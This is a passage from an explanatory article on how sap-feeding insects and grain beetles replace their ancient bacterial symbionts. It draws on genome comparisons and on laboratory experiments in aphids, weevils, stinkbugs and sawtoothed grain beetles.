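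Sharpshooters, a group of leafhoppers, fit the dietary explanation better. Their ancestors had *Sulcia* and *Nasuia* (a relative of *Zinderia*) and probably drank phloem. Today's sharpshooters drink xylem and have *Baumannia* in place of *Nasuia*. The *Baumannia* genome has 686,192 letters of DNA (Wu, Daugherty and colleagues, 2006, *Metabolic Complementarity and Genomics of the Dual Bacterial Symbiosis of Sharpshooters*), about six times as many as the smallest known *Nasuia* genome. Bennett and Moran think its additional pathways may make up for nutrients missing from xylem. But they also suggest that *Baumannia* may have made the new diet possible, in which case the change of symbiont led to the change of diet.

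### Did the newcomer push *Zinderia* out?

The *Sodalis* relative that replaced *Zinderia* in some spittlebugs lives in a different type of cell from the one that houses *Zinderia* in others. Bennett and Moran infer from this that it first settled in separate cells while *Zinderia* was still present. One living spittlebug has both bacteria, along with a third. Koga, Bennett and colleagues suggest that this insect may be partway through a replacement, but the three-way partnership could also be stable.

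A period of overlap is consistent with both decay of the old symbiont and a newcomer that benefited the insect more, since the newcomer could have become useful before the old symbiont disappeared. Invasion also remains possible, because two bacteria in different cells can still compete for the insect's resources and for places in the egg. Some relatives of *Sodalis* enter many kinds of insect cells using much the same machinery as disease-causing bacteria, so the ancestor of the spittlebugs' symbiont may have needed no help from the insect to enter its cells.

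Such bacteria spread easily, which may help explain why the same few groups keep appearing as replacements. *Symbiotic cornucopia of the monophagous planthopper Ommatidiotus dissimilis (Fallén, 1806)* notes that a partnership with *Sodalis* usually results from replacement, and lists spittlebugs and grain weevils as examples. Gil and Latorre add that many new partners come from groups already known as pathogens or facultative symbionts of sap feeders. Whether an insect replaces its symbiont may therefore depend on which bacteria it encounters as well as on the state of the old symbiont.

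Some meadow spittlebugs may already be replacing *Sodalis* in turn. *Till evolution do us part* (Kolasa, Kajtoch and colleagues, 2023) examined 90 insects of six *Philaenus* species from across Europe and Asia. All 90 had *Sulcia*, and 88 had *Sodalis*. One of the two without *Sodalis*, a meadow spittlebug from Iran, had *Pectobacterium*, which may supply nutrients in other insects. The other, from a related species in Greece, had abundant *Rickettsia*, which nobody has shown to be an obligate source of nutrients in any sap feeder. Two of the 88 had little *Sodalis* and a lot of *Pectobacterium*.

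These could be early replacements, but they could also be passing infections. Kolasa and colleagues identified the bacteria from a short piece of the 16S gene and had no suitable specimens from those populations for microscopy. If the replacements are real, a symbiont's genome does not have to shrink to the size of *Zinderia*'s before an insect can lose the symbiont. Decay could still explain the loss, because mobile elements have disabled so many *Sodalis* genes that the bacterium might fail while its genome is still fairly large.

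### Why a decayed relative proves little

Biologists can't sequence the *Zinderia* that the ancestor of the Philaenini lost, so they infer its condition from *Zinderia* in other spittlebugs, which has a tiny, damaged genome. The lost symbiont's genome was probably in a similar state, but this is weak evidence that its condition caused the switch.

Finding an eroded symbiont in the relatives of an insect that has switched partners is weak evidence that decay caused the switch. Nearly all ancient symbionts that pass only from mother to offspring have eroded genomes, whether or not their relatives have been replaced. Suppose 95% of them are badly eroded. We would then expect to find an eroded symbiont in the insect's relatives about 95% of the time even if an invader caused the switch, which is almost as often as if decay did. The same problem applies when Gil and Latorre call the new partners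 "healthier". Whatever caused the switch, almost any bacterium that has recently arrived from outside will have a larger and more complete genome than one that has lived in insects for 200 million years.

The surviving symbionts are also, by definition, the ones that insects have kept. *Zinderia* still makes its three amino acids with 208,000 letters of DNA, so a spittlebug can live with a very eroded symbiont. *Alternative Transmission Patterns in Independently Acquired Nutritional Cosymbionts of Dictyopharidae Planthoppers* compared *Sulcia* and *Vidania* from planthoppers whose lineages separated about 200 million years ago. The *Vidania* genomes had only 122,000 to 136,000 letters, but both bacteria had kept essentially the same genes for making nutrients. Many aphids also have a much-reduced *Buchnera* and no second obligate partner.

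Decay may be more harmful than it looks in surviving insects, because those with the worst symbionts may have replaced them or died out. Gene lists can also fail to show a decline in performance, since an intact gene may produce a slow or unstable enzyme. The insect may hide the damage too. According to Bennett and Moran, the genomes of mealybugs and of psyllids, another group of sap feeders, contain genes that help build their symbionts' outer layers. A symbiont can therefore lose such genes and still work, but it places a growing burden on its host.

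A damaged old symbiont found beside a newcomer may have decayed only because the newcomer arrived first and made its genes redundant. The splitting of *Hodgkinia* in cicadas is better evidence that decay can harm the insect before any replacement, since it occurs in cicadas that have no fungus to replace it. But some of those cicadas have coped by putting more bacteria into each egg, so even harmful decay need not lead to replacement.

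### Why *Sulcia* usually stays

In cicadas, spittlebugs and sharpshooters, *Sulcia* has stayed while its companion has changed. A general tendency for old symbionts to decay cannot explain this difference unless something also makes one partner more vulnerable.

Age does not seem to be the reason. Koga, Bennett and colleagues conclude that *Zinderia*, like *Sulcia*, descends from a bacterium in the common ancestor of cicadas, leafhoppers, planthoppers and spittlebugs. Bennett and Moran date this pair to more than 270 million years ago, so the two partners were about equally old when the spittlebugs replaced one of them.

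*Sulcia* may last longer because it changes more slowly. Kolasa and colleagues found the same version of the 16S fragment in the *Sulcia* of all their spittlebugs, but 33 versions in *Sodalis*. These counts exaggerate the difference, because one *Sodalis* genome can contain several versions of the gene. They also don't show how fast *Zinderia* was changing before it disappeared. And *Sulcia* may change slowly because it is important to the insects, if selection quickly removes those in which it works badly.

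The number of nutrients each partner makes is a more promising explanation. *Sulcia* makes eight of the ten essential amino acids in cicadas and seven in the spittlebug with the sequenced *Zinderia*, so a newcomer has much more to take over from *Sulcia* than from its companion. Bennett and Moran explain that the newcomer duplicates some of the old symbiont's pathways, and that one of the two later loses its copy of each. If each keeps something the other has lost, they become a co-obligate pair.

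A symbiont that makes many nutrients could be harder to lose than one that makes few, even if a newcomer can make them all. Suppose that for each amino acid, the old symbiont and the newcomer are equally likely to lose the pathway first. The insect can do without the old symbiont only if that symbiont loses all of its pathways. The chance of this is (1/2)^2, or one in four, for a companion that makes two amino acids, and (1/2)^8, or one in 256, for *Sulcia*, which makes eight. These figures are illustrations rather than estimates, because real symbionts do not lose genes at equal rates and pathways can share genes. The loss of duplicate pathways may be unfinished in the meadow spittlebug, since Koga and Moran found that the *Sodalis* relative still has some pathways that *Sulcia* also has.

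Planthoppers offer a partial test because their division of labour is reversed. *Vidania*, which appears to be related to *Zinderia*, makes seven of the ten essential amino acids. In the planthopper survey by Michalik and colleagues, some species had *Vidania* without *Sulcia*. Here too, the partner with more functions stayed, which suggests that *Sulcia* usually persists because of how many functions it performs, not because it is especially durable. However, the survey counted species rather than separate losses, and many other planthoppers have lost both bacteria.

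### A fungus that replaced both partners

Eared leafhoppers show that insects can lose even *Sulcia*. In *Fungal and bacterial endosymbionts of eared leafhoppers of the subfamily Ledrinae*, Nishino, Tanahashi and colleagues (2016) examined three species from Japan and Taiwan. They copied symbiont genes from 17 insects and used fluorescent probes to look for bacteria in the tissues.

*Ledropsis discolor* had *Sulcia* in its bacteriomes and a fungus in its fat body. The other two species, *Ledra auditura* and *Tituria angulata*, had a fungus but no sign of *Sulcia*. None of the three had a detectable relative of *Nasuia*, the usual companion of *Sulcia* in leafhoppers. The fungi grouped together on the family tree, among species of *Ophiocordyceps* that kill insects.

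Nishino and colleagues propose that the fungus entered a common ancestor and replaced the *Nasuia* relative first. *Ledropsis* would have remained at that stage, while in the other lineages the fungus went on to replace *Sulcia*. This order fits the idea that a partner with few functions is easier to replace. A fungus would also be well suited to replace *Sulcia* too, since the sequenced fungal symbionts of an aphid and a cicada can make all the amino acids. If such a fungus loses pathways much more slowly than *Sulcia*, the odds calculated above change. For example, if *Sulcia* has a 90% chance of losing each duplicated pathway first, its chance of losing all eight is 0.9^8, or about 43%.

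The evidence for the two steps is thin, however. Nishino and colleagues studied three of about 300 species of eared leafhoppers and could not work out how the three are related. The leafhoppers' fungi might descend from several closely related parasites that entered different leafhoppers separately. Nobody had sequenced the fungal genomes, so the fungi's ability to make the missing amino acids was assumed. *Ledropsis* may never lose *Sulcia*. Cicadas have repeatedly replaced *Hodgkinia* with fungi, yet every known cicada still has *Sulcia*. *Sulcia* may matter more to an insect that drinks xylem, or the two partners may be bound together by more than amino acids.

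The evidence from leafhoppers does not show what caused either step. The *Nasuia* relative may have been decaying when the fungus arrived, or the fungus may have been a parasite that became useful only later. *Sulcia* could then have disappeared for a different reason. A replacement that began as an invasion could even end with *Sulcia* decaying, once the fungus had made *Sulcia*'s genes redundant.

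### Telling the causes apart

The spittlebug with three bacteria could help show whether *Zinderia* decayed before or after *Sodalis* arrived. Biologists could sequence its *Zinderia* and compare it with the *Zinderia* of close relatives that never acquired *Sodalis*. If the same mutation has broken a gene for making tryptophan in all of them, the damage probably came before *Sodalis*. If the gene is broken only in the species with *Sodalis*, the arrival of *Sodalis* may have allowed it to decay. If the spittlebug's *Zinderia* still works fully, that would count against decay and leave two main explanations: *Sodalis* was more useful to the insect, or it invaded.

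Researchers would have to measure the insects to choose between those two. If further sampling finds a population in which some females carry *Sodalis* and others *Pectobacterium*, biologists could breed both kinds with males from a single stock for several generations. Because mothers pass on the symbionts, the two lines would keep their different bacteria while the insects' own genes became alike. Any lasting difference in the number of young would then suggest an effect of the symbionts. Rearing the insects on several plants and at several temperatures would show whether the same symbiont is better under all those conditions.

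Even a fair comparison might not explain a replacement that happened for reasons unrelated to either symbiont. Mitochondria, the structures that release energy inside animal cells, also pass from mother to young. *Positive selection on mitochondria may eliminate heritable microbes from arthropod populations* (2021) raises the possibility that selection on mitochondria can remove a symbiont. If a helpful mitochondrial mutation arises in a female without the microbe, her descendants spread and the microbe becomes rarer. An obligate symbiont should be safe from this, because a female without it has few or no young. But if some females carry the old partner and others a working replacement, the mutation could spread whichever symbiont is inherited with it.

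Bell-Roberts and colleagues surveyed *Sulcia*'s companions across many insects and found no link to diet. Diet is therefore unlikely to be a general cause, though such a broad comparison can miss a move to a slightly different plant. Adelgids, which have moved to new conifers, may be an exception.

A similar test of decay would check whether symbionts with more eroded genomes at the start of a branch were more likely to be replaced along it. Manzano-Marín and colleagues came closest with their aphid family tree, which suggests that losing a few vital genes matters more than the overall state of the genome. But those aphids added a partner and kept *Buchnera*, and the two known replacements of *Buchnera* are too few for a statistical test.

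## What must a newcomer do to take over, and has it been done in the laboratory?

Family trees show that insects have often replaced their symbionts, but not how a newcomer takes over. Experiments can follow at least some of the steps. *Experimental Sodalis infection eliminates ancient insect symbiont* (Krüsemer, Carvalho and colleagues, 2026) sets out four conditions for a replacement. The newcomer must colonise the insect and persist in it. It must pass efficiently to the insect's offspring. The old symbiont must disappear. The newcomer must also take over the old symbiont's role and do the insect more good than harm.

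### What makes each step hard

An insect's immune system attacks invading bacteria with small toxic proteins called antimicrobial peptides, along with other defenses. A newcomer must first avoid triggering this response or withstand it. *Sodalis praecaptivus*, the free-living relative of many insect symbionts, withstands it partly by altering its outer membrane so that the peptides do less damage.

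The newcomer must also avoid killing its host. As *S. praecaptivus* multiplies, it releases a signal molecule that switches off its genes for insect-killing toxins. Su, Lin and colleagues, in *Rational engineering of a synthetic insect-bacterial mutualism* (2022), injected weevil eggs with a mutant that could not make the signal. Only one of the 55 eggs hatched, and that larva was uninfected, whereas 29 of 58 eggs injected with the ordinary strain hatched.

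A bacterium that suits one insect may harm a closely related one. *Symbiont interactions with non-native hosts limit the formation of new symbioses* (2018) describes an experiment with two strains of *Hamiltonella*, a facultative symbiont, and three lines of pea aphid. Some strains killed many aphids or stopped them from reproducing when researchers injected the bacteria into a line other than their own.

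It is harder for a new bacterium to reach the next generation in animals than in single-celled hosts. Biologists have already replaced symbionts in ciliates, single-celled organisms that divide in two, so bacteria inside them end up in the daughter cells. In an insect, a bacterium can fill the blood and still die with its host because it never enters an egg. Su and colleagues saw this when they injected *S. praecaptivus* into 33 adult maize weevils. The infection took hold in 28 of them, but none of the 30 offspring they tested carried it. The bacteria had stuck to the outside of the ovaries without getting in.

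Even a bacterium that enters eggs may miss some of them. Suppose an uninfected female leaves one surviving daughter on average, an infected female leaves *w*, and a fraction *t* of those daughters inherit the bacterium. Each infected female then leaves *wt* infected daughters on average. If only mothers pass the bacterium on, it spreads when *wt* is greater than 1 and dies out when *wt* is less. If half the daughters inherit it, infected females need more than twice as many surviving daughters as uninfected ones, but if 15 out of 16 inherit it, about 7% more is enough. A newcomer with poor transmission must therefore benefit its host greatly from the start.

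The old symbiont has the advantage over a newcomer because nearly every egg receives it and the insect has an organ to house it. It could still disappear if the newcomer crowds it out or makes its genes redundant, so that they decay.

A newcomer with a complete set of genes for making amino acids may still release very little to the insect, because free-living bacteria make amino acids for their own growth and usually shut down the pathway when they have plenty. It may even consume nutrients that the insect needs.

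### Why a period of overlap protects the insect

The order in which a newcomer meets these conditions matters. If an aphid lost *Buchnera* before another microbe could supply its amino acids, it would leave no descendants in which the newcomer could improve. An insect that depended less on its symbiont would give the newcomer more time. Suppose 1,000 females have lost their old symbiont, the newcomer does only part of the old symbiont's job, and each female leaves an average of 0.7 surviving daughters. After 20 generations, fewer than one female would remain (1,000 × 0.7^20 ≈ 0.8). A mutation that improved the newcomer enough to stop the decline would have to arise and spread before then.

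If the old symbiont is still working, the insects can keep up their numbers while the newcomer changes. The newcomer could have thousands of generations to acquire useful mutations, and the old symbiont would not have to disappear until the newcomer could perform the old one's function.

Overlap between the old and new symbionts also has disadvantages. The insect has to feed two populations of bacteria, and as long as the old symbiont supplies enough of a nutrient, selection only weakly favours a newcomer that supplies more. The newcomer then needs some other way to persist, such as protecting the insect from parasites or passing to almost every egg while doing the insect little harm.

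Psyllids, small sap feeders related to aphids, offer a natural example of a newcomer replacing an old symbiont. Every psyllid analysed carries the bacterium *Carsonella*, whose genome has only 158,000 to 174,000 letters. The second symbiont varies between lineages, which *Highly Reduced Complementary Genomes of Dual Bacterial Symbionts in the Mulberry Psyllid* (2024) interprets as a sign of repeated infection and replacement.

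In the genus *Cacopsylla*, the usual second symbiont is *Psyllophila*. *Carsonella* makes most of the essential amino acids, and *Psyllophila* makes the rest, along with vitamins and carotenoid pigments, according to *Seasonal wild dance of dual endosymbionts in the pear psyllid Cacopsylla pyricola* (2023). Both live in the same bacteriome. Microscope images in *Division of labor within psyllids* (2023) show *Carsonella* mainly in separate cells around the edge and *Psyllophila* in the centre, inside a syncytium, a large cell with many nuclei.

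Corretto, Starhova and colleagues (2025), in *Evolutionary dynamics of obligate endosymbiosis in the psyllid genus Cacopsylla*, found that *Cacopsylla pyrisuga* has *Carsonella* but no *Psyllophila*. Its syncytium, the part of the organ where *Psyllophila* lives in the other species, instead contains a *Sodalis* with a larger genome. The family trees of *Carsonella* and *Psyllophila* match that of the insects, so the ancestors of *C. pyrisuga* probably had *Psyllophila* and lost it.

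*Carsonella* stayed throughout, so these psyllids never lost their main source of essential amino acids. They would still have needed the amino acids that *Psyllophila* made, which suggests that *Sodalis* arrived before *Psyllophila* disappeared. Corretto and colleagues also found facultative *Sodalis* and *Serratia* in this psyllid genus, so suitable bacteria do live in these insects without being essential to them. Where such a bacterium shares an insect with both old partners, the overlap has begun, but it need not end in replacement. We also cannot tell from living species how long the overlap lasted in the ancestors of *C. pyrisuga*.

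### Two ways to replace *Buchnera* in pea aphids

In a 2003 experiment, Koga and colleagues kept pea aphids reproducing with *Serratia symbiotica* in place of *Buchnera*. The experiment met the first two conditions, since *Serratia* persisted and passed to the young for many generations. It did not meet the third, because the researchers had removed *Buchnera* themselves.

Aphids without *Buchnera* reproduced only if they carried *Serratia*, but in normal aphids *Serratia* suppressed *Buchnera* and reduced the insects' growth and reproduction. Selection should therefore work against *Serratia* in healthy aphids unless it brings another benefit, such as protection from heat. It would become valuable if *Buchnera* failed for a reason unrelated to *Serratia*. The standard for meeting the fourth condition was also low in this experiment, since an aphid can survive and reproduce while doing much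 worse than one with a healthy *Buchnera*.

In 2015, Nancy Moran and Yueli Yun instead replaced one strain of *Buchnera* with another. *Always and Forever*, from the University of Texas at Austin, explains that this was possible because some of an aphid mother's *Buchnera* leave her cells and float freely before entering the cells of the embryo developing inside her. For a short time, injected bacteria can take the same route.

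Moran and Yun used aphids whose *Buchnera* coped poorly with heat. In such strains, a single-letter DNA deletion nearly abolishes the normal response of one heat-protection gene. They kept the aphids at 35°C for four hours to reduce the native bacteria, then injected *Buchnera* from another pea aphid line. The injected strain replaced the native one, and later generations inherited it. The aphids also tolerated heat better.

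This experiment met all four conditions with the help of the heat treatment. It shows that a pea aphid does not need the particular strain of *Buchnera* it inherited. But both strains came from pea aphids, so the injected one already had the genes for supplying amino acids, living in bacteriocytes and entering embryos. An unrelated microbe would have to acquire any of these abilities that it lacked. Moran planned to try exchanging *Buchnera* between aphid species next.

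### An engineered bacterium in weevils

Su and colleagues tried to turn the free-living bacterium *Sodalis praecaptivus* into a useful symbiont of the maize weevil. This weevil is a close relative of the rice weevil, and its native *Sodalis* also supplies tyrosine for the cuticle. They used antibiotics to produce weevils without this native symbiont. Because injecting adults had not led to infected offspring, they injected *S. praecaptivus* into eggs, where it could reach the cells that later form the ovaries.

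The procedure was inefficient. In one batch of 96 eggs, preparation killed 38. Of the other 58, 29 hatched and only six grew into adults, but all six were infected. The infection was visible in living weevils because the bacterium carried a gene for a red fluorescent protein.

The researchers followed the descendants of one infected pair for ten generations. All ten of the first-generation offspring they tested had the bacterium, but from the second generation on only about half inherited it. In each generation, they chose glowing, infected weevils as parents. Without that selection, and with no advantage to infected weevils, a bacterium passed to half the young in each of ten generations would remain in only about one weevil in 1,000 (0.5^10). Infected weevils developed as quickly as uninfected ones and showed no obvious abnormalities.

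The native symbiont made weevils less likely to inherit *S. praecaptivus*. In nine other lines without the native symbiont, an average of 78% of the first generation inherited *S. praecaptivus*, compared with 19% in nine lines that still had the native symbiont. Five of the latter nine lines produced no offspring infected with *S. praecaptivus*, although the native symbiont reached almost every egg. Both bacteria lived in the same bacteriome cells, and *S. praecaptivus* was denser there than in the bacteriomes of weevils without the native symbiont. The native symbiont causes bacteriomes to grow to full size, so it can provide a newcomer with a place to live while hindering its passage to offspring.

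To make the newcomer useful, Su and colleagues deleted its *tyrR* gene, whose protein normally limits production of the amino acids tyrosine and phenylalanine. Insects can convert phenylalanine into tyrosine. Bacteria without the gene made more of both amino acids and released them. The researchers injected this strain into symbiont-free eggs and compared the resulting weevils with those given the ordinary strain or one unable to make the two amino acids.

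Weevils with the strain that could not make tyrosine had the palest cuticles. Those with the ordinary strain were darker, but still paler than weevils with no symbiont, probably because the bacteria were consuming the insects' tyrosine. Weevils with the engineered strain were about as dark as symbiont-free ones. This strain also benefited its hosts, as larvae carrying it developed faster than symbiont-free larvae, though not as fast as those with the native symbiont.

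The weevil experiment therefore met the first condition and partly met the second. It did not meet the third, because antibiotics had removed the old symbiont. On the fourth condition, the engineered strain was better than no symbiont but worse than the native one. Su and colleagues measured transmission over ten generations in the ordinary strain, not the engineered one, so they did not show that the engineered strain's benefit would last.

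### Single mutations in a stinkbug's gut bacterium

Deleting one gene was enough to make *S. praecaptivus* release tyrosine, and four other single deletions made it release tyrosine and phenylalanine in laboratory tests. Experiments on the stinkbug *Plautia stali* likewise suggest that a bacterium can become useful through very small genetic changes. This insect's natural symbionts live in its gut, and the young pick them up from the egg surface. Researchers can replace those bacteria on the eggs with *E. coli*.

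Krüsemer and colleagues describe the main result of such an experiment, which Koga and others published in 2022. A single mutation in either of two *E. coli* genes, *cyaA* or *crp*, made the bacterium beneficial to the stinkbug. Both genes belong to a control system that makes bacteria use their preferred sugar first by holding back genes for using other foods. Wang, Koga and colleagues found in *Disruption of methionine synthesis repressor makes Escherichia coli mutualistic to host stinkbug* (2026) that disabling the gene that restrains methionine production also made *E. coli* beneficial. Deleting *tyrR* had a similar effect on *S. praecaptivus* in weevils.

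These results bear mainly on the fourth condition. *E. coli* colonised the insects, but it could reach the next generation more easily than a symbiont that lives inside cells, because it only had to be on the eggshell. Su and colleagues suspect that entering ovaries and eggs takes more complex genetic changes than releasing a nutrient. If so, the bacteria most likely to replace an intracellular symbiont are those that can already enter eggs, which would help explain why *Sodalis* has taken over in so many insects.

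### An invader that eliminated an old symbiont

The experiments on pea aphids, weevils and stinkbugs did not show whether a newcomer could remove an established symbiont without antibiotics or heat. Krüsemer and colleagues tested this in the sawtoothed grain beetle, using the same fluorescent strain of *S. praecaptivus* that Su and colleagues had put into weevils. The beetle's own symbiont, *Shikimatogenerans*, is only distantly related to *Sodalis* and lives in four bacteriomes in the abdomen.

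*Shikimatogenerans* has a very eroded genome. Kiefer, Batsukh and colleagues (2021), in *Inhibition of a nutritional endosymbiont by glyphosate abolishes mutualistic benefit*, found about 308,000 letters of DNA and 299 genes for proteins. Its only known service to the beetle is to make prephenate, which the beetle turns into tyrosine. Beetles without it have a cuticle about 30% thinner but can still live and breed in the laboratory, which made the experiment possible.

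The researchers injected about 6,000 *Sodalis* cells into the abdomens of adult females and gave control females only salt solution. The experiment had seven batches, each with 50 females per treatment. After a week, all 297 surviving females injected with *Sodalis* glowed red, and none of the 305 surviving controls did. Genetic tests suggested that each infected beetle now contained more than 10 million of the bacteria.

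*Sodalis* also entered the ovaries and young eggs, although the researchers had injected it into adults. On average, 93.75% of an infected mother's larvae inherited it. Infected males did not pass it to their young or mates. The same bacterium had failed to reach the next generation after injection into adult weevils, and it also fails to do so in fruit flies. Its ability to enter eggs therefore depends on the host as well as its own genes.

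The infection was very harmful. About 80% of control beetles survived the 80 days of observation, but almost none of the infected beetles did, and more than half of the infected beetles had died by day 50. Infected females also had far fewer young. The researchers checked 1,555 larvae from control mothers for fluorescence but only 227 from infected mothers, which suggests the scale of the difference. The infected offspring grew up with paler cuticles than the controls, a sign that they were short of tyrosine, though their cuticles were no thinner.

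To see what happened to *Shikimatogenerans*, Krüsemer and colleagues cut beetles into thin sections and marked the two bacteria with different fluorescent probes. In the injected mothers, *Sodalis* was in the blood, fat body, nerve cord and ovaries, with smaller numbers in the bacteriomes. In their offspring it was more common in the bacteriomes, but some bacteriocytes were full of it while others in the same organ had almost none.

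Two of the 12 infected offspring examined had no detectable *Shikimatogenerans*. Two generations later, it was missing from all six infected beetles (five adults and a pupa). All ten control beetles from the same generation or later still had it. If infection had nothing to do with the loss, the chance that the six of these 16 beetles without the symbiont would be the six infected ones would be one in 8,008.

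That calculation assumes the six beetles were independent, but they may not have been. They were the few infected survivors of that generation, and some may have shared a mother or grandmother. If one of those females had already lost *Shikimatogenerans*, all her descendants would lack it, and several of the six absences would reflect a single loss. The sample is also too small to show that the symbiont had disappeared from every infected line. Even if 40% of such beetles still carried it, all six beetles in a random sample would lack it about 5% of the time (0.6^6). The experiment is good evidence that *Sodalis* can eliminate *Shikimatogenerans* within three generations, but it doesn't provide a precise estimate of how often this happens.

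### How *Sodalis* may have displaced it

On average, injected mothers and their infected offspring had about as many *Shikimatogenerans* cells as the controls, so the number did not fall gradually. But where *Sodalis* was abundant, the old symbiont's cells were misshapen and at least 30% longer than normal. These damaged bacteria may have been able to live in an adult but not to enter her eggs or colonise her embryos. The researchers did not examine the second generation under the microscope, so they could not see exactly when the old symbiont was lost.

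They also measured which genes were active in the bacteriomes. In the beetle, 150 genes changed their activity after injection and 46 did in the next generation, with the strongest changes in immune genes. *Shikimatogenerans* hardly responded, and none of its 276 analyzed genes reached the researchers' threshold of a twofold change. The largest change, about 1.7-fold, was in a gene for breaking down the amino acid proline, which might indicate a shortage of amino acids.

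Genome erosion could explain the weak response, because *Shikimatogenerans* has lost the usual genes for switching other genes on and off. It has also lost its cell wall, which may make it easier to damage. The Max Planck Institute for Chemical Ecology's *Millions-of-years-old insect symbioses are surprisingly fragile* (2026) gives erosion a decisive role in the symbiont's defeat. This seems plausible but goes beyond the evidence, since a bacterium that changed its gene activity might also have died.

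The maize weevil gives a rough comparison. Its native *Sodalis* has a much larger genome than *Shikimatogenerans*, and in the weevil it was the newcomer, *S. praecaptivus*, that often failed to reach the young, as one would expect if genome erosion makes a symbiont easier to displace. But the two insects differ in many other ways, and researchers injected the weevils as eggs but the grain beetles as adults. A better test would put the same newcomer into closely related insects whose old symbionts have eroded to different degrees.

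Krüsemer and colleagues think that competition for food may have caused the damage. *Shikimatogenerans* makes only one nutrient, prephenate, so the beetle must supply its bacteriomes with everything else the symbiont needs, and *Sodalis* could consume those supplies. Consistent with this, the gene for an enzyme that turns phenylalanine into tyrosine was more active in infected offspring. The beetle's immune response to *Sodalis* could also have harmed *Shikimatogenerans*. The experiment cannot separate these causes, and both may have contributed.

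Whatever the mechanism, an invader can eliminate an old symbiont without first becoming useful to the host. Before this experiment, biologists had mostly assumed that a newcomer would become beneficial before the old symbiont disappeared. That order remains more likely in an aphid, which cannot reproduce without a symbiont. The grain beetle could tolerate the opposite order because laboratory conditions were easy, with oat flakes for food and 60% relative humidity. In a dry grain store, losing *Shikimatogenerans* would have made an already harmful infection worse.

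### Three conditions out of four

Krüsemer and colleagues conclude that *Sodalis* met the first three conditions in grain beetles but not the fourth. Even the first comes with a limit, because they kept the infection going by mating infected beetles with each other, away from competition with healthy ones, and then killed the last infected beetles for microscopy. In a mixed population, 93.75% transmission would not make up for such heavy losses in survival and fertility, so *wt* would be well below 1 and the infection would die out.

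They argue that *Sodalis* could still become a useful partner. It passes only from mother to young in these beetles, so strains that harm their hosts less should leave more descendants. Its *crp* gene is highly active in the beetle, and a mutation in the same gene made *E. coli* helpful to stinkbugs. Researchers could alter *crp* in *Sodalis*, or give the beetles the strain that releases tyrosine. The beetles' high death rate would leave little time for such mutations to arise by chance.

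| Newcomer and host | Persisted | Reached offspring | Old symbiont eliminated | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Serratia* in pea aphids (Koga and colleagues) | Yes | Yes | By the researchers | Yes without *Buchnera*; harmful beside it |
| Another *Buchnera* strain in pea aphids (Moran and Yun) | Yes | Yes | Yes, with the help of heat | Yes, better heat tolerance |
| *S. praecaptivus* in maize weevils (Su and colleagues) | Yes, for ten generations | About half | By the researchers | Engineered strain only; less than the native symbiont |
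| *E. coli* in stinkbugs (Wang and colleagues, and earlier work) | Yes | On the egg surface | By the researchers | Yes, after one mutation |
| *S. praecaptivus* in grain beetles (Krüsemer and colleagues) | Yes, for three generations | 93.75% | Yes, in all six beetles examined | No |

No experiment has replaced a strictly obligate symbiont with an unrelated microbe without lasting harm to the insect. Pea aphids with *Serratia* came closest, because they lived without *Buchnera*, which aphids normally need to reproduce. But researchers had to remove the *Buchnera*, and the aphids' survival did not show that *Serratia* was as good a symbiont.

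A full demonstration would start with aphids that carry both healthy *Buchnera* and an unrelated newcomer. *Buchnera* would have to disappear without drugs or heat, and the aphids would then have to produce as many young on ordinary plants as aphids that still had it. The ancestors of *Geopemphigus* replaced *Buchnera* with an unrelated bacterium, so the process is possible. However, they may have had thousands of generations to do it, while the longest of these experiments lasted a few dozen.

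## Does replacement end the dependence or only change the supplier?

In almost every known replacement, the insect changes its supplier but still depends on a microbe for the same function. One group of aphids lost *Buchnera* and acquired a fungus, which ended their dependence on *Buchnera* in particular. They still needed a microbe to make essential amino acids, because the sap they drank contained too few.

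Researchers can test dependence directly in the rice weevil by removing *Sodalis*, its replacement symbiont. In the humidity experiment by Kanyile and colleagues, weevils without *Sodalis* failed to multiply in dry air. The evidence that cicadas and aphids depend on their replacement fungi is less direct. Whole species carry the fungi, and those whose genomes have been sequenced have kept the genes for making the amino acids that sap lacks.

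### How closely the insect fits its new partner

As a symbiont loses genes, the insect often evolves ways to compensate for the loss, which may suit only that symbiont. *Symbiont replacements reset the co-evolutionary relationship between insects and their heritable bacteria* (Mao and Bennett, 2020) examined what happens to this support after a replacement by comparing the aster leafhopper, which still has the ancestral pair *Sulcia* and *Nasuia*, with the glassy-winged sharpshooter, in which *Baumannia* has replaced *Nasuia*.

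Both insects support their symbionts with genes acquired from other organisms, extra copies of their own genes, and genes that originally supported mitochondria, but the sharpshooter has fewer of these systems. Its support for *Baumannia* is limited and adapted to that bacterium, which has a larger genome than *Nasuia* and can do more for itself. The sharpshooter also lacks some of the genes the leafhopper needs to sustain *Nasuia* and its own strain of *Sulcia*.

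A replacement can therefore leave an insect less integrated with its new partner than its relatives are with the old one. The sharpshooter probably couldn't go back to *Nasuia*, however, because it couldn't support one with a genome as eroded as that of the leafhopper's *Nasuia*. Two species are too few to show how the difference arose. The sharpshooter's ancestors may have lost support genes after the replacement, or the leafhopper's ancestors may have gained them after the two lineages separated.

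Other changes that a symbiont led to in its host insect may remain after the symbiont is replaced. Bennett and Moran report that aphids are vulnerable to bacterial infections and have lost many of the immune genes that other insects use against bacteria like *Buchnera*. Replacing *Buchnera* would not restore those genes.

The organ that houses the symbiont, called the bacteriome, may have to evolve again. Krüsemer and colleagues found no bacteriomes in the infected grain beetles that had lost *Shikimatogenerans*. The organs may have failed to develop or shrunk too much to see.

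Choi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Parallel evolution of Bacteroidota as long-term endosymbionts of insects*, found signs of how such an organ evolves in scale insects, a large group of sap feeders that includes the mealybugs. Symbionts with large genomes, which are probably the newer ones, were scattered through the insect, many of them in the fat body. Those with the smallest genomes tended to live in compact organs. Armoured scale insects are one exception, because they still keep an ancient symbiont in scattered cells.

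Scale insects may also stay compatible with a group of bacteria after losing a symbiont from that group. Choi and colleagues suggest this because, in some branches of the insects' family tree, they found newly acquired symbionts related to ones that the same branch had lost earlier. If so, these insects can change partners, but only within a limited range of bacteria. Alternatively, the same kinds of bacteria might keep returning because scale insects often encounter them. Sampling the bacteria's free-living relatives could help settle this, but most remain unsampled.

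### The new symbiont decays too

According to Bennett and Moran, a new symbiont can slow an insect's descent into the "rabbit hole" of dependence, but its genome eventually undergoes the same drastic decay. *Sodalis* bacteria show early and late stages of this decay. *Winding paths to simplicity* reports 3,993 intact genes and only 61 broken ones in the free-living *S. praecaptivus*, and describes two of its relatives in insects as being in the early stages of massive decay. Choi and colleagues found a much later stage in a scale insect, whose *Sodalis* has the smallest genome of any known symbiont of this kind.

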